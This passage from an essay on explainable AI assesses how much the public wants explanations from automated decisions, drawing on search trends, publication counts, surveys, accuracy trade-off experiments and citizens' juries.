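Even a perfect count of these searches would mostly measure interest among people who already know the terms. "Interpretable machine learning" is a specialist phrase that students, programmers and researchers have obvious reasons to look up. It is also the title of a textbook by Molnar, so some people searching for it probably wanted the book. CK might have searched for "why was I refused a phone contract", which would not have counted towards either term. The index can therefore rise because universities have added a course, and it can stay flat even when thousands of people want to know why a bank turned them down.

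The growing use of chatbots makes recent values harder to interpret. Google Trends excludes searches that Google's own products generate, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, as Ota and Hayashizaki explain, and it has no record of questions that people ask other companies' chatbots. Because the index measures a share of searches, the move to chatbots lowers it only if the subject loses a larger fraction of its searches than Google loses overall. Suppose that, in the invented country, half of the searches for the subject move to chatbots but only a quarter of all searches do. The subject's share falls from 8.4 to 5.6 per million and the index from 84 to 56, although interest has not fallen. If half of all searches move as well, the index stays at 84. People who want to know about explainable AI are probably among the keenest users of chatbots, so the first case seems more likely.

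### Counting papers

Publication counts avoid some of these problems because they are actual numbers. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a research database, for several phrases.

| Phrase | Works in an earlier year | Works in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable machine learning | 4 (2014) | 960 |
| Explainable artificial intelligence | 22 (2018) | 1,963 |
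| Interpretable artificial intelligence | 1 (2019) | 64 |
| Trustworthy artificial intelligence | 13 (2020) | 76 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3 (2022) | 23 |

Research on the subject has grown, but the counts depend heavily on the search terms. Replacing "machine learning" with "artificial intelligence" in the first phrase reduces the 2024 figure from 960 to 64. The search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found nothing from 2016, even though Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME that year. Part of the later growth therefore comes from researchers adopting a common name for work they were already doing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also point out that much of the research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, has appeared on blogs and forums that the databases do not cover.

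Jacovi (2023) tried to be more thorough in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* and collected 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. A search for papers matching at least two keywords found 3,101 of them. The rest came from other researchers' lists and from following citations, so the keyword search alone would have missed about 40 per cent. Jacovi could not rely on "xai" by itself because it is also a personal name. Outside computer science, the literature grew fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021, with especially large increases in medicine.

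The count of 960 papers also does not show whether interpretability has become a larger part of machine learning, because the whole field has grown greatly since 2014. Google Trends, by contrast, gives a term's share of searches but not the number of searches.

Neither figure would measure public demand in any case, because researchers have their own reasons for choosing a subject. Santana and colleagues credit much of the term's spread after 2016 to a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Such a programme funds papers whether or not patients and borrowers want explanations. Researchers have also seldom checked whether their explanations suit the people who might use them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced an explanation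 method. One in five tested the method with users, and one in three supported it only with examples that looked convincing.

Growth in the number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how much people search for it. Ahmed took 26 heart and chest conditions and treatments and correlated each one's annual search index with its number of publications from 2004 to 2024. The correlation was significantly positive for ten of them, such as acid reflux (0.92), significantly negative for six, including lung cancer (−0.68), and not significant for the other ten, including heart transplants (0.06). Ahmed interprets the negative correlations as waning public interest in conditions that researchers continue to study. A falling share of searches can also mean that people are searching more for other things, so the public may be no less interested in lung cancer than before.

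### What people say when researchers ask

Surveys can reach people who have never heard of explainable AI. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each one be explainable, even if it performed accurately, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

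The team repeated the survey with samples that matched the US and UK populations in age, sex and race, using the word "understandable" instead of "explainable". The average ratings were 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. In both countries, people rated explanations about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher when the AI allocated something scarce, such as jobs or loans.

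Most of the scarce things were also important, so those surveys could not separate the effects of scarcity and importance. Nussberger and colleagues therefore wrote four versions of each of five situations, such as allocating vaccines, combining high or low stakes with a plentiful or limited supply. All 84 participants rated every version. High stakes and scarcity each made explanations more important to them, and neither effect depended on the other.

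Participants gave up nothing by making these ratings, and people readily agree that a desirable thing is important when a researcher asks about it. An open question prompts them less. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from 75 countries to a question about how an AI language model should behave. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter mentioned, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for the model's claims, which would let them check an answer without knowing how the model had produced it. Others wanted expert opinion, or even unpopular views.

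The answers averaged about 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, not everything the respondents cared about. The respondents were English-speaking online workers describing a chatbot, not a system that might refuse them a loan. Their answers are therefore compatible with the high ratings for explanations in parole decisions, but they suggest that a survey that asks only about explanations will overstate how prominent explanations are in people's minds.

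### How much accuracy people would give up

When Nussberger and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy, people continued to value explanations about as much. But when a more explainable system was less accurate, they prioritized accuracy, especially when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. These were the same conditions that had made explanations seem most important. The two findings are consistent, because a patient can want an explanation for a diagnosis but care more that the diagnosis is correct.

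An experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, appears to show that people value explanations. After using one of four kinds of explained image classifier, participants stated the lowest accuracy at which they would switch to a model without explanations. On average they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, 8.2 for a medium-risk one such as an automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 for a high-risk one such as driving a car. If the explained model were right 80 per cent of the time in the high-risk task, the model without explanations would have to be right 90.9 per cent of the time, making fewer than half as many mistakes.

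Taken literally, the answers mean that people value explanations more as the risk increases. A simpler interpretation is that people named the accuracy they expect for each task. Someone who believes that a self-driving car should be right at least 95 per cent of the time might type 95 whether or not the other model came with explanations. People may also want a clear improvement before they switch from any model they have just used. Asking some participants about two models without explanations would have shown how much of the 10.9 points was due to the explanation.

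Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) asked 154 people to choose between a readable rule and a black box for predictions about income, credit and reoffending, and showed them the estimated accuracy of both. About 80 per cent accepted the rule when it was up to 4 per cent less accurate. Roughly another 20 per cent of participants rejected it when it was 5 per cent less accurate, but at least 30 per cent still chose it when it was 25 per cent less accurate.

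These are relative losses. If the black box is right 80 per cent of the time, a 4 per cent loss leaves the rule right 76.8 per cent of the time, and a 25 per cent loss leaves it right 60 per cent of the time, with twice as many mistakes as the black box. Some participants may have wanted a reason almost regardless of the loss in accuracy, and others may have liked a particular rule because it sounded sensible. Most were computer science or business students, so the percentages do not describe the public. But they show how an average can mislead. If 30 people in a hundred demanded 20 extra points of accuracy before giving up explanations and the other 70 demanded 4, the average would be 8.8, which none of them chose.

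All of these choices were hypothetical. Nussberger and colleagues cite one study of actual behavior, in which people used a system that recommended jokes. Those who found the system opaque avoided its recommendations even when they knew it was more accurate than a human. However, a bad joke does little harm, so people could act on their dislike of black boxes at little risk.

### Why the choice depends on the decision

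People may choose differently once they have time to think about a particular decision. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry each spent five days considering the choice between accuracy and explanation. Their 36 members heard from expert witnesses with different views, discussed four situations in groups and then voted for one of three systems. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report the votes in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

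| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | Almost no explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

High stakes alone cannot account for this pattern, because a criminal justice decision can change a life as much as a transplant can. The jurors' reasons suggest they considered what a person could do with the explanation. It could show a rejected job applicant what to improve, or help people find and correct a bias in the system. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and one juror gathered from the evidence that such patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. On kidney transplants, a group in Coventry wrote, "When you win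 the lottery you just need to know that you won". Still, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, so some of them voted against something they valued.

The jurors heard far more evidence than a survey can provide, but there were only 36 of them, and most had applied through a job website. The organisers also picked accuracy levels that made the choice clear, and these did not necessarily match real systems. As the pneumonia models showed, a readable model can be as accurate as a black box, so it is not always necessary to choose between accuracy and explanation.

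Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), a team from Google and two market research firms, adapted the juries' method for *A cold, technical decision-maker*. They held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The workshops covered a stroke diagnosis, a job application, a credit score and a law enforcement case. The voting procedure changed between workshops, so the team did not publish the votes. The results therefore show the range of opinions but not how common each one was.

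Some participants preferred the most accurate system if it came with a right of appeal. One American did not expect to understand an explanation and was content with a score that they could discuss with someone. Another objected that "You need the explanation to make the appeal". CK's experience supports the objection, since she could not tell which facts to dispute. An appeal can work without an explanation, though, if a staff member reviews the whole case afresh and has the power to change the result. Such a review would also involve a human being who could consider circumstances that the formal criteria left out, which many participants wanted.

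Participants also disagreed about what a high accuracy rate meant for them. A German participant said that if a system worked in 19 cases out of 20, there was no need to know how. Others imagined being the twentieth case, and one of them worried that if every employer used the same system, a rejected applicant could send a thousand applications and be turned down each time without learning why. But hardly anyone needs an explanation for a parking fine when a photograph shows the car in the wrong place.

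A few people wanted explanations for the sake of medical knowledge rather than their own case. A Finnish participant thought that doctors might learn something from a system that explained its diagnoses, whether or not it was right. A German participant was willing to be examined by a system that outperformed doctors. Their only reservation was that people would lose their knowledge of the disease without explanations.
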